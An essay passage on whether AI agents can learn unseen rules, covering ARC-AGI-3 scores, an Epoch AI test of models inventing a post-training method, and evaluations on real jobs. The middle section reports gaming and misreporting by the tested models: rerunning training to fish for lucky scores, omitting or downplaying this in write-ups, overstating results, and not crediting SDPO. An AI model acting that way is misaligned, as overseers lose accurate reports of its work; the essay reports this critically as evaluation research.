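The standard set-up is close to learning by reflection. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative set-up preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the alternative, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard run cost $26,000 and the alternative run cost $19,000.

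So with the same weights, the model could learn nearly every game, but it scored 37 points lower when the software kept less of what the model had worked out. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official set-up because the software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. I read the 62.7% partly as a measure of how much a very capable model still fails to write down.

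GPT-6 Astra's method resembles that of the agent in *Schema*, which wrote its theory of an environment as a program. According to ARC Prize, the model expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it is unlikely to have found the rules by trying everything.

These results are strong evidence that the best models can learn rules they have never seen. The results still fit the weak form of the assumption, because a player needs ideas about what kinds of rule a game might have. Developers may have given their models plenty of practice at similar games, which would give the models more of these ideas.

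The ability is far from universal. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of visual puzzles with worked examples, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8% on the two tests, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. The software could account for some of the gap, given its effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest pass rate on Vals AI's leaderboard when given expert-written skills to follow. A model can apparently be very good at using written expertise and poor at discovering rules for itself, so a company that chooses a model for the first ability may not get the second.

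Professional knowledge differs from these games. A game responds to every action at once, and losing has no consequences. An agent that explores enough will find all of a game's rules, whereas some of the expense agent's rules are known only to a finance manager until a claim breaks one.

### Inventing a training method

Research also requires people to find out things nobody has told them, but experiments are slower and their results harder to interpret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

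Epoch compared the two models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

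Sol and Fable 5 are older than the models with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the difference in models explains part of the contrast. The feedback is also much poorer. A training run takes hours of computing and returns a score that depends partly on luck and doesn't show which part of the method helped. There is also no short list of candidate methods to try.

Both models made their results depend more on luck. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show they understood that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new and important their methods were.

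If either agent had saved its write-up as a lesson, it would have read in its next session that a nearly useless method worked. The models could recognise a bad test, so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Better testing keeps false lessons out of memory only if the agent records the results accurately.

By the time Epoch finished the study, developers had released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

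Astra's result suggests that stored knowledge made the difference, and Owen and Bye think memorisation explains most of its score. But Astra was also a stronger model than Sol, so the comparison doesn't separate knowledge from general ability. Epoch came closer to separating them by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper. Knowing the method helped, but none of the models matched the original result, whether they had memorised the method or been given the paper.

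### From invented games to real jobs

Epoch has also tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It applies the standards it would apply to an employee, and the models have to gather the context they need. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In a later round that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of six models met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

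Those scores aren't on the same scale as ARC-AGI-3's, and a model could score low for many reasons besides missing knowledge. Still, they make it hard to argue that an agent that can master an invented game will learn a real job just as easily.

The three gains would help the expense agent with different problems. A model that knows more about accounting might attach the itemised invoice on its first try, but it still wouldn't have the Leeds code in its weights. A better tester might check its rule about filing before noon by filing a claim in the afternoon, if the company allows it to experiment with real claims. A model with better judgment about what to record would save the code 4471, with the date and the claim it came from, instead of a reminder to check cost-centre codes.

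All three gains may come too late for relocation costs. The agent's notes cover only hotels, taxis and restaurants, and unless it notices this and asks finance about other expenses, it will learn that there is a rule for relocation only when the system rejects somebody's claim.
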